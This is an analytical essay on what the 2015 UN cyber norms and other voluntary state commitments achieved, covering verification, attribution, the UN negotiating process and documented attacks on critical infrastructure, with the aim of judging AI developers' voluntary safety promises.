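# What voluntary cyber norms achieved and what they predict for AI safety commitments

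## How to tell whether an unverifiable promise worked

Voluntary cyber norms are public promises by governments about what they will and will not do to other countries' computer networks. The best-known are the eleven norms of responsible state behaviour that a UN expert group agreed in 2015. *UN Norms*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, still treats that text as the high point of the UN's cyber negotiations. Other promises came from pairs of states, from NATO and from coalitions of governments and companies. None is legally binding, and no inspector can check whether those who made them keep them. The leading AI developers have since made similar promises about the safety of their most capable models, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, so the older cyber record is a natural source of evidence about what such promises achieve. That record needs careful reading,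 because a promise can go unbroken without having changed anything.

### Norms, verification and attribution

Political scientists mostly use Peter Katzenstein's definition of a norm as a set of "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, divide this into four parts: a group to which the norm applies, a behaviour, a basis for calling that behaviour right or wrong (law, politics, professional culture), and the shared expectation itself. Diplomats cannot create the shared expectation by drafting a text. Finnemore (2017) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that American condemnation of commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm against it. One began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Diplomats use the word more loosely,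 for any expectation that states have written down and publicly endorsed. The eleven UN norms meet this looser definition, but whether they meet Katzenstein's depends on what states expect of each other in practice.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that creates no legal obligation and carries no agreed penalty for breaking it. States chose this form for cyberspace partly because they could not agree on binding rules. According to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, the United States saw itself as the superior power in cyberspace and did not want such rules to limit its operations, while Russia and China wanted a treaty largely to constrain American and allied capabilities.

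Verification is an agreed procedure by which others can check whether a party keeps its promise. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divides the process into monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement on compliance. It also reprints sixteen demanding principles that the UN Disarmament Commission developed in 1988. Under these principles, verification should produce clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance, in good time, and should cover all relevant weapons, facilities and activities. International inspectors carried out this kind of verification in Iran under the nuclear agreement that took effect in January 2016, an example used in *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024).

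An agreement can be legally binding without providing for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no mechanism for checking its parties' compliance, and France at first refused to join for that reason. *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2011) recounts that by the 1980s there were serious doubts about whether some parties were complying, and some of those doubts were correct.

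Cyberspace is harder to inspect than a laboratory or an enrichment plant. EUNPDC's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) describes cyber capabilities as changing combinations of software, expertise and working practice, mostly dual-use and embedded in civilian systems. An inspector would have to read a state's code and watch its staff. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed experts on the problem for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023). Pleil said in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* that experts see no chance of verification, mainly because it would be so intrusive. Pleil concluded that agreements should ban certain actions rather than tools.

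In place of verification, states have attribution, which means establishing, and sometimes announcing, who carried out a cyber operation after someone has discovered it. This is a poor substitute, mainly because it covers only the operations that are discovered. The SolarWinds espionage campaign, allegedly Russian, became public in December 2020, after the intruders had used one supplier's software to enter dozens of government and private systems. A count of known intrusions made that autumn would not have included any of them.

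Discovering an intrusion does not settle who carried it out either. Finnemore and Hollis cite Solar Sunrise, an intrusion that the United States thought was the work of a state but that three teenagers had carried out. Even a correct accusation may persuade nobody, since the accused can deny it and the proof often rests on secret sources. *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* (Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US defence department, warns that without clear evidence that can be published, other states may hesitate to punish anyone on the victim's word alone.

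Attribution also never produces evidence of compliance, as a site inspection can, because an investigator who finds no intrusion may have missed one. The number of publicly attributed attacks each year depends on how many took place, how many of them victims discovered, and how many of those a government was able and willing to attribute. If the number falls after a promise, attackers may have held back or hidden better, or accusing them may have become diplomatically awkward. If it rises, investigators may just have improved.

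### Restraint and action

Some promises are promises of restraint, such as a state's promise not to damage another's power grid or a company's promise not to release an unsafe model. Others are promises of action, such as strengthening one's own defences or publishing a policy. Mazarr and colleagues distinguish in nearly the same way between negative norms, which prohibit conduct, and positive norms, which encourage states to adopt a practice.

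A promise to do something is easier to check than a promise to refrain from something. A government that keeps a promise to build up its cyber defences leaves evidence, such as a budget, an office or perhaps a statute. A company that promised a safety policy either has one to show or does not. But a state that keeps its promise not to attack power grids leaves no such evidence. Observers would see the same thing if the state had never wanted to attack, had tried and failed, or had hidden access that nobody had yet found.

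The form of a promised action is much easier to check than its substance. A policy can exist and say little, so the wording of the promise matters a good deal. Finnemore and Hollis borrow a legal distinction between rules, which fix the required conduct in advance; standards, which leave someone to judge the conduct afterwards; and principles, which only give a general direction. The US Federal Trade Commission set a standard when it told companies holding other people's data to keep "reasonable" security, and someone then had to decide what was reasonable. With a voluntary commitment, it is often unclear who decides, and the party that made the promise tends to end up judging its own performance.

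### How a promise can change conduct

Norms can grow out of habit when nobody challenges a repeated practice. In Finnemore and Hollis's example, people at a week-long meeting choose seats more or less at random on the first day, and by the end of the week they think of the chairs as belonging to particular people. In May 2014 the US indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, partly to stop commercial espionage from becoming normal in this way. But most norms that matter for policy come from norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or states that frame a problem, propose a rule and recruit supporters. They use incentives (trade deals, sanctions), persuasion, and socialisation, in which a state conforms because membership of a group it values requires it. If enough important actors join, adoption can reach a tipping point and spread quickly. Nobody can forecast when that will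 happen, and Finnemore and Hollis accept that failure may be the most common outcome. Mazarr and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2020, judged that very few cyber norms, if any, had got beyond the first stage of emergence.

A written promise could still affect its maker's conduct in several ways, the most familiar being reputation. Leaders who break an established norm may find other states reluctant to deal with them and their own public less willing to support them, and Mazarr and colleagues stress that this can restrain even leaders who think the norm is wrong. Political scientists call the domestic penalty an audience cost. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016) distinguishes the penalty for breaking any public pledge from the extra penalty that may arise when the pledge was also law. Breaking a voluntary commitment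 can bring only the first.

A state may also keep a promise because of reciprocity, which is separate from reputation. It holds back because its rival does, and expects that if it cheats, the rival will stop holding back too. Both reciprocity and reputation depend on somebody noticing a breach.

Domestic rules and offices depend less, if at all, on outsiders being able to detect violations. Finnemore and Hollis describe how organisations can write a norm into their procedures and professional training, so that staff keep following it after the original incentive has faded. A legal adviser who has to approve an operation can stop it without any foreign government knowing that it was being considered. This may be the most valuable mechanism for promises that outsiders cannot verify, but it is also the hardest for them to observe.

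Finally, a promise gives other people a standard to organise around, even when its maker was insincere. The Soviet Union accepted the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Accords with no intention of honouring them. Campaigners could then judge Soviet conduct against the text, and the group Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, formed to do so. An insincere promise can gradually lead to compliance over the years, so an early verdict may be premature.

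### What would have happened anyway

A state may keep a promise not to do something even though the promise had no effect on its behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who attributed the exceptions to ambiguity or limited capacity rather than cheating. They use the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose agreements they can keep, so high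 compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues propose measuring depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one.

A related worry is that only states already willing to comply will sign. Economic treaties offer data to test this. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter forbids signatories to restrict their current accounts, and Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to do so. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, corrected statistically for whatever had led states to sign, and the estimate fell to 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other modelling choices. They found that within von Stein's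 own model, the correction alone lowered the effect only from 13.7 points to 9.8 for countries that had just imposed restrictions, and from 16.4 to 12.9 a year later. When they matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to the original estimate. They also argued that a treaty can both select states that intend to comply and constrain them afterwards, because a government that meant to comply when it signed may later face temptations it did not foresee.

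Their argument depends on treaties being difficult to ratify, which gives a government that doesn't intend to comply a reason to stay out. A voluntary commitment is easy to make, so its signatories may include some that never wanted to do what it forbids and others that intend to do it anyway. The promise doesn't change the behaviour of either group.

Writing during Russia's war in Ukraine, Depp (*In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*) argues that norms come from what states repeatedly do, and mostly not from diplomatic texts. Depp adds that if infrastructure escapes the worst of cyber attack in future wars, it will be because such attacks achieved little. Mazarr and colleagues were more hopeful. They noted that no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive attacks on another, and thought that a modest set of norms might be taking root, helped by the fear that a destructive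 enough attack would bring an armed reply. Low usefulness, fear of retaliation and respect for a norm all predict the same absence of attacks, so we cannot tell from that absence which explanation is right.

Timing can be evidence that a promise worked if conduct shifts soon after it and no sanction or threat arrived in the same months. But parties may start to comply before they sign. In one of Simmons and Hopkins's matched samples, the rate at which future signatories imposed restrictions fell from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years before signing. They might have eased restrictions anyway, or the coming commitment might already have been influencing them. Comparison with similar actors that did not sign is stronger evidence, but hardly any such actors exist for the eleven UN norms because the General Assembly adopted them for all states. Internal documents that surface through leaks,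 trials or inquiries can show whether anyone mentioned the promise when the decision was made. The evidence is most persuasive when a state gives up an operation it had good reason to want, or a company holds back a profitable product, and the promise is both the stated reason and the best explanation available.

### When a breach pays

For a party that is tempted, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. A breach pays when

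G > d × a × r × C

where G is the gain from the breach, d the chance that somebody discovers it, a the chance that somebody then publicly attributes it to the right party, r the chance that anyone responds to the attribution, and C the cost that the response imposes.

In an invented example, a state has promised not to carry out a certain kind of intrusion, and a successful one would be worth 10 units to it. The chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the chance of public attribution after discovery is 40 per cent, and the chance of a response after attribution is 50 per cent. The state would lose 40 units from a response, but the overall chance of one is only 10 per cent. Its expected loss is therefore 4 units, and it still gains by breaking the promise. Doubling the severity of the response raises the expected loss to 8 units, which is still less than the gain. If inspectors instead raised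 the chances of discovery and attribution to 90 per cent each, with the response kept at 40 units, the expected loss would be 16.2 units and the state would no longer gain by breaking the promise.

Downs and colleagues say that deterring a violation requires a punishment that hurts the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it. When detection is uncertain, the punishment has to be proportionally larger, which in the invented case means more than 100 units. Deeper promises require still larger punishments because they forbid more valuable things. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

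If a company promises an action, such as publishing a policy, and fails to do it, people will almost certainly notice and know which company is responsible. The comparison then depends only on whether anyone responds and how much the response hurts the company.

This account leaves some things out. A legal adviser can block an operation even if outsiders would never discover it. Discovery can also reduce the gain directly, since a spy whom the victim has noticed may lose access to the network even if no accusation follows. And a party that sees nothing to gain from a breach will keep the promise even if the expected penalty is zero.

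The same four questions can be put to every case, whether the promise came from a state or a company:

1. **What did the parties promise?** Restraint or action, in what words, and how far did it ask them to depart from what they were already doing?
2. **What changed?** Did conduct shift after the promise, and could a sanction, a threat or a loss of interest account for the shift?
3. **Who noticed breaches?** Was it the victim, a rival government, a private firm or a journalist, how long did it take, and how much would they probably have missed?
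4. **What followed?** Did anyone name the party responsible, did anyone act on it, and did the response cost that party more than the breach had gained?

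## The eleven UN norms of 2015

The UN norms began as a substitute for a treaty. In 1998 Russia proposed a binding agreement on cyber security. States did not reach consensus on the proposal, so Russia suggested that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) study the subject instead. A GGE is a panel of experts from a limited number of states, and it negotiates a report by consensus. The cyber groups worked under the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

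The first group failed in 2004 because of American opposition, according to James Lewis's RUSI commentary. The second produced a report in 2010 that noted a "lack of shared understanding" about norms and recommended more talks (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). In 2013 a third group agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The fourth met between July 2014 and June 2015 and included eleven voluntary norms in its report, UN document A/70/174. Later that year the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and, in resolution 70/237, called on every member state to be guided by it.

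The next group ended in 2017 without agreeing on a report. States then ran two processes in parallel, a sixth GGE with experts from 25 countries and an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) open to any member state. Both reached consensus in 2021. The OEWG reaffirmed the norms, and the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) added guidance on each of them. A second OEWG met from 2021 to July 2025. Kastelic counts more than 800 interventions on norms over its eleven sessions, but delegations never agreed on a new norm. Most wanted to carry out the existing norms, while a smaller group, including Russia, Cuba and Iran, wanted additional norms or a treaty.

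The second OEWG agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It has annual plenaries, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years, and any state can block a decision. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* observes that making the process permanent removes the deadline that used to force states to agree on a text, while the disagreement about a treaty remains. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July.

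### Three prohibitions and eight requests

The norms are lettered (a) to (k). Three cover conduct that states should avoid, and the other eight cover actions they should take.

| Norm | What a state should do or not do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | Restraint |
| (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public | Restraint |
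| (k) | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use its own for attacks | Restraint |
| (a) | Cooperate on measures that make cyberspace more stable and secure | Action |
| (b) | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution | Action |
| (d) | Consider how best to share information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use | Action |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights and privacy online | Action |
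| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Action |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack | Action |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain and stop malicious tools from spreading | Action |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies | Action |

Some norms combine action and restraint. Norm (e) is grouped with the actions but also implies restraint, since the 2021 guidance warns against arbitrary mass surveillance. Norm (c) is worded as a prohibition but also requires action. Once a government knows that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act, or another state notifies it in good faith, the guidance expects it to take reasonable steps to end the activity. It should acknowledge the notification, but doing so does not imply agreement. It does not have to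 monitor everything on its networks, and it may ask for help if it lacks the means to act. According to Kastelic, states still disagree about whether this is only a voluntary norm or also a legal duty. Israel and Portugal treated it as voluntary in the OEWG, while the Netherlands and the EU saw a legal obligation.

Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, and in return forbids governments to use them for attacks. The GGE suggested that states publicly declare they will not misuse their teams, which would at least make part of the promise of restraint visible to outsiders.

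Most of the promises of action are loosely worded. States should take "appropriate measures" or "reasonable steps", and each state decides for itself what those are. Under norm (h), a government that receives a request for help need only offer what it has the capacity to give, and need not achieve any particular result. Norm (d) is looser still, because states should only "consider how best to cooperate", which, read literally, does not commit them to cooperating.

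### What the infrastructure norm leaves out

Norm (f) is the closest the UN has come to putting power stations and hospitals off limits, though each of its qualifiers narrows the promise. Under it, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" cyber activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public.

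The reference to international law narrows norm (f) most. A state can break the norm only by doing something already unlawful, and the United Nations guidance confirms that the norms do not restrict conduct that the law permits. A state at war, for example, may sometimes lawfully attack a power station that supplies the enemy's forces, and the norm would not prohibit the attack. At most, the norm gives states a political reason, as well as a legal one, to obey rules that already bind them.

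The same qualifier makes a breach hard to establish, because governments have not settled what the law forbids in cyberspace. Only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's membership, had published a position on the question by October 2026, according to UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). A government accused of breaking norm (f) can therefore argue that the operation was legal, as well as deny carrying it out.

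"Knowingly" covers a government that sponsors hackers and understands what they are doing, but it gives an excuse to one that supplies money or tools and deliberately doesn't ask how they are used. "Intentionally" leaves out accidents, even though malicious code can spread far beyond its target. An attacker whose code shuts down a hospital it never aimed at can say it didn't intend the damage. It is unclear from the grammar whether intent is also necessary for the second half of the norm, on impairing services.

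Each state also decides which of its systems are critical. The guidance gives examples, including health care, energy, water, finance, telecommunications and elections, and adds that omitting a sector does not condone attacks on it. This flexibility helped a very mixed group of countries agree, but there is no common list against which to judge an attack.

Norm (f) covers only damage or impairment, so it does not cover spying. An intruder who copies a utility's files has not damaged the utility or interrupted its service, and neither has one who gains hidden access to the control systems and leaves it unused until a crisis. The second practice is called pre-positioning, and a state can do it on a large scale without violating the wording of norm (f). Lewis proposes a separate norm against placing malware on other countries' infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption. That norm would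 hardly be needed if the 2015 text already covered pre-positioning.

Other parts of the framework come a little closer to ruling out spying and pre-positioning. The guidance on norm (i) suggests that states consider prohibiting hidden functions, and the exploitation of software flaws, where these could compromise the confidentiality or working of systems, including critical infrastructure. If states followed it strictly, it would rule out much of both practices, but it is only a suggestion for national measures, attached to a norm about supply chains. A hidden intrusion might also violate another state's sovereignty, but that legal question remains unsettled.

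### Why the major powers kept espionage out

Lewis's explanation in the RUSI commentary is that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations, and that UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage because it is too difficult politically. States have long accepted spying in practice, and international law does not generally forbid it. Espionage and sabotage are also hard to tell apart, because both require the same hidden access to a network, and a victim who finds an intruder may not know which one it is facing. A ban on pre-positioning would be hard to enforce without restricting intelligence work, and a state that gave up peacetime access would find it harder to launch a cyber attack in wartime.

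Russia and China argued that naming the law of armed conflict would legitimise fighting in cyberspace, which they wanted to treat as a zone of peace. The 2015 report ended up mentioning that law's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without identifying their source. Lewis adds that some Western governments were content with the impasse because it did not restrict their own freedom of action.

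Governments also disagree internally. Devanny (2025) makes this point in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, citing a remark by the security researcher Dave Aitel. Diplomats draft the consensus texts, while military and intelligence agencies defend their own capabilities in domestic discussions or carry on regardless. An agreed norm may then record what a foreign ministry finds acceptable but have little bearing on what the rest of the government does.

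Lewis also sees no cyber incident with an effect comparable to that of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms talks. The United States and China did agree in 2015 to limit commercial spying, but their agreement did not cover espionage for national security.

Leaving out the hardest subjects made agreement possible in 2015, but those subjects still came up later. In February 2025 the American delegate to the OEWG condemned China's pre-positioning in critical infrastructure. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of expert comments, records that China replied by asking whether the United States would assure the world that it had never done the same.

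### What states put in place

The clearest results of the norms are the tools diplomats created to apply them. The first OEWG recommended in 2021 that governments survey their own implementation, and UNIDIR hosts a voluntary survey they can use. It helps a state identify norms it lacks the laws or staff to carry out. South Korea and Ghana told the second OEWG that the survey had helped their policymaking. Russia and Iran opposed such tools, although Russia had submitted a review comparing its own laws with the norms. The survey relies on governments' own accounts of what they have done, and the final OEWG report of 2025 did not mention it explicitly.

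In 2023 states asked the OEWG's chair to draft a checklist of practical actions under each norm, and the draft appeared in 2024 as an annex to the group's third progress report. Many states supported it, Egypt and the United States had reservations, and Cuba and Iran opposed it. Negotiators dropped the annex from the final report in July 2025 as part of a compromise over how to mention new norms, which disappointed many delegations, according to the policy tracker Digital Watch. States agreed to keep discussing the draft in the Global Mechanism, but eleven years after the norms were agreed, they still have no finished list of what implementing them involves. Even a finished checklist would require little of states, since Lewis points out that some of its requirements are as modest as acknowledging receipt of a message.

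The directory of contact points is more tangible. It gives governments named diplomatic and technical contacts in other states, so that an official who sees an attack coming from abroad knows whom to call. The second OEWG set it up, and the experts in the RUSI collection count it among that group's main achievements. It belongs to the UN process, since the 2021 GGE had discussed a global directory and norms (c) and (h) both depend on states being able to reach each other. But in July 2026 EU Cyber Direct still listed turning it into a functioning crisis tool as a task for the coming years, and Colombia told the plenary of obstacles to active participation. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by the Russian information-security association NAMIB, says that Russia also pressed for improvements.

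Lewis doubts that such contacts can do much for peace, because most of the countries exchanging information are unlikely to attack one another. Cold War confidence-building measures worked between the likely belligerents. They included advance notice of military movements and limits on forces, both of which are hard to apply to operations that depend on secrecy. A directory can still help a small state deal with a criminal attack, but it is less useful when the government being contacted ordered the operation.

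The position papers on international law are less closely connected to the norms. The 2021 GGE encouraged states to share their legal views, and the UN published a collection of contributions from the experts' governments. Talita Dias, one of the RUSI contributors, credits side events and parallel discussions around the second OEWG with encouraging more states to develop positions, and calls those positions the OEWG's main legacy on international law. The African Union and the EU have adopted common positions. Norm (f) depends on what international law forbids, so each paper makes it somewhat clearer what that state thinks it has promised.

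Capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the laws, skills and response teams they need to follow the norms, has probably done the most practical good. Devanny calls it arguably cyber diplomacy's "greatest tangible achievement". South Africa's expert had insisted on including it in the 2010 report, and one of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups is now devoted to it. One fellowship enabled dozens of women who could not otherwise have attended to join OEWG delegations. Its funding is less secure. Devanny noted in July 2025 that the United States and Britain were cutting assistance programmes and diplomatic staff. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, delegates from developing countries urged it to get a UN voluntary fund working. The OEWG had left that fund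 unresolved.

Domestic laws and procedures are the hardest steps to trace to the norms, though some governments do credit them. Thailand says it built the norms into its cyber security plan for 2022 to 2027, and Brazil says they guided the national strategy it adopted in 2025. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the norms in principle and wrote its own checklist, which Thailand is using for its next plan. These are the governments' own statements, but they at least connect particular documents to the norms. The connection is weaker where a law has other obvious purposes. South Africa's Critical Infrastructure Protection Act of 2019, for example, serves public safety and the economy at home. Before the 2026 plenary, the EU submitted an account of the laws and bodies it uses to carry out each norm. Many of these protect the EU's own networks, and member states would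 have needed something like them without any UN text.

The same difficulty arises with software flaws. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep it secret to break into other people's systems. Norm (j) encourages reporting, and the 2021 guidance suggests policies to guide such decisions, along with legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Neither obliges a government to disclose what its own agencies find. The United States already had a procedure for weighing disclosure against secrecy, which the White House described publicly in April 2014, more than a year before the norm existed. The norm therefore cannot be the source of the idea, though it may have helped spread it.

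Nearly all these steps concern defence, cooperation or reporting. Under the guidance on norm (f), states should also adopt policies and laws to ensure that their own cyber activities respect the norm, with "comprehensive review and oversight". These internal checks do not depend on detection by outsiders. At the 2026 plenary, however, Italy cited its use of encryption to protect critical infrastructure as an example of how it implements norm (f). Encryption is a sensible precaution, but it belongs under norm (g) and does not show how Italy or any other state would stop an unlawful operation of its own.

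### Flouted rules or a common vocabulary

Devanny thinks diplomats congratulated themselves too much when the OEWG ended. Devanny considers the norms obvious at best, and at worst broken so routinely that they undermine confidence in the whole process. This criticism applies most to the three prohibitions. Cyber crime has grown since governments promised not to let others misuse their territory, and pre-positioning appeared to be worse in 2025 than in 2015. Public attribution embarrasses the culprits but does not seem to restrain them, and harbouring cyber criminals has apparently done little damage to Russia's reputation.

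Some of this evidence against the norms is weaker than the rest. Devanny gives no example of an attack on an emergency response team, so the verdict on norm (k) is only an assertion. Norm (c) covers only internationally wrongful acts that a state knowingly permits, not cyber crime in general. Pre-positioning falls outside the wording of norm (f). Devanny may well be right that states have ignored the purpose of the prohibitions, but the drafting is also at fault, because governments can do much of what Devanny complains about and still claim to have complied.

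Lewis, in the RUSI commentary, mainly blames a lack of accountability, but also the lack of agreed verification. Violations of sovereignty happen constantly, often come to light late, and no longer shock anyone. Lewis compares the norms with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement among states that limit their exports of missile technology. Its members share intelligence about compliance and have very rarely broken its rules, which Lewis attributes to their common view of the danger. So a voluntary promise can work without inspectors if the parties want the same thing and can see enough of what the others are doing. The eleven norms, by contrast, apply to 193 states, some of which regard each other as targets.

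The best case for the UN process is more modest. In the RUSI collection, Louise Marie Hurel argues that UN diplomacy works by building up a system of references. Once states have agreed on a phrase, later resolutions repeat it, and governments can invoke it against each other. France and Czechia have both cited the norms when publicly attributing cyber operations. A victim can now point to a text that the accused government has endorsed, instead of first having to explain why the conduct was wrong. Campaigners used the Helsinki Accords in the same way.

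The norms have universal endorsement, but that support is weaker than it looks. Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing them, but Cuba and Iran have questioned their legitimacy because a small group wrote them in 2015, and Cuba repeated in 2026 that they are not universally accepted. Broad acceptance is also unsurprising because the norms are voluntary and forbid so little. The process did give governments common terms for arguing about cyber operations. There is much less reason to think that the norms stopped any government from carrying out an operation it wanted, and neither Devanny nor the norms' defenders name a case in which they did.

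### Accountability at the 2026 plenary

Delegates discussed the norms on 21 July 2026, the second day of the plenary. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript, shows that the old division over whether to add new norms largely remained. South Korea and the Pacific island states wanted the existing norms implemented before anyone drafted more. Botswana considered the eleven sufficient, and thought this argument mattered less than poorer countries' lack of means to apply them. Brazil was open to both implementation and new norms, provided there was consensus.

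China asked for new norms on subjects including artificial intelligence, data security and supply chains. It also wanted stronger protection for critical infrastructure, including a rule against stealing key data from it. That rule would extend the norms to a form of espionage, a subject the 2015 text avoided. The proposal does not show that China would accept limits on its own intelligence services.

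Vanuatu asked what the commitments require in practice and how anyone can know whether states are meeting them. Its emergency warnings and disaster relief across 83 islands depend on digital systems, and it invited other states to affirm that norm (f) protects such systems. It also wanted the Mechanism to discuss what should count as evidence of implementation, and offered to be candid about its own unfinished work.

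The answers mostly involved states reporting on themselves. The Netherlands proposed developing the checklist into a voluntary reporting instrument and cited the EU's submission as a model. Portugal spoke of moving on to a formal system of mutual accountability but did not describe how it would work. Self-reports could show whether a government has a response team or a law on critical infrastructure, but not whether its intelligence service had hacked into another country's power grid.

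Cuba argued that voluntary norms depend on political will and that the yearly rise in attacks proves them inadequate. It called for a binding treaty with permanent monitoring, and suggested starting from the indicators in the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index. But that index measures how well countries have organised their own cyber security, so using it would not make forbidden operations easier to detect. According to NAMIB, Russia also emphasised binding agreements. A treaty would make the promises legally binding, but no easier to check.

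Outside experts might notice some of what governments leave out of their reports, but states have been reluctant to let them take part. Lewis recalls a dinner in 2013 at which an American technology company invited the GGE's negotiators to speak, and none of them did. EU Cyber Direct reports that 92 organisations applied for accreditation to the Mechanism in 2026 and that states blocked 50 of them. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

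The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to UNIDIR's summary of the plenary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, Australia and Egypt will lead the first group's discussion of emerging threats to critical infrastructure. South Africa and Malawi have asked for particular attention to norms (f), (g) and (h). The groups' recommendations will still need consensus in the plenary, where the states with the most active cyber forces each have a veto.

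## Whether attacks on critical infrastructure changed

The General Assembly called on states to follow the eleven norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers switched off part of Ukraine's power grid. They had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies and used the companies' remote controls to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface. The hackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connected control rooms to substations, so engineers had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours.

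A second attack, on 17 December 2016, struck a transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut roughly a fifth of the capital's supply for a little over an hour. The malware, which researchers named Industroyer, could send commands directly to the substation's equipment, so nobody had to work the controls by hand. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of operations that included both blackouts. The officers belonged to a unit that security companies call Sandworm. The indictment describes their work in detail, but no court has tested the evidence at trial.

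States had sabotaged industrial equipment before the norms existed. Insurance Journal's *Iran-Israel Conflict Spreads to Hacks on Banks, Crypto* (2025) ties Stuxnet, the operation uncovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. But no publicly confirmed case of hackers causing a blackout predates December 2015.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They entered its management system through a badly configured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Ukraine's armed forces and civilians across Europe used the network. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. The EU, Britain and the United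 States blamed Russia that May. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne had already found that the malware resembled earlier malware that the US government linked to Russia, but the governments published little evidence of their own.

### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the company and several Western governments link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their foreign partners reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Nobody has publicly reported a power cut or a failed water supply as a result.

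The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future conflict. They based this on the choice of victims, some of which held little worth spying on, and on the hackers' interest in routes from office networks to industrial controls. The group mostly used tools already installed on the victims' computers, so investigators had little distinctive malware from which to infer its purpose. China denies responsibility, but American officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Chinese diplomats had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

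Interface considers later disruption the only possible aim of the intrusions into energy and water systems. That is plausible for a break-in at a small water utility, but Interface also accepts that outsiders often cannot tell preparation for disruption from espionage, and that the aim can change during an operation.

China is not the only state that has prepared this way. Interface's examples include malware placed in parts of Russia's power grid for use if certain conditions connected with election interference arose. American newspapers have attributed such operations to the United States, but their reports rest largely on unnamed officials, so the public evidence is weaker than for Volt Typhoon.

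### Sabotage in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers entered the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that did not require a second proof of identity. They logged in to many of the industrial controllers with default passwords and loaded corrupted software that made them restart endlessly. They also gave other devices unreachable network addresses to slow repairs. Grid companies lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity, much as the German turbines had in 2022.

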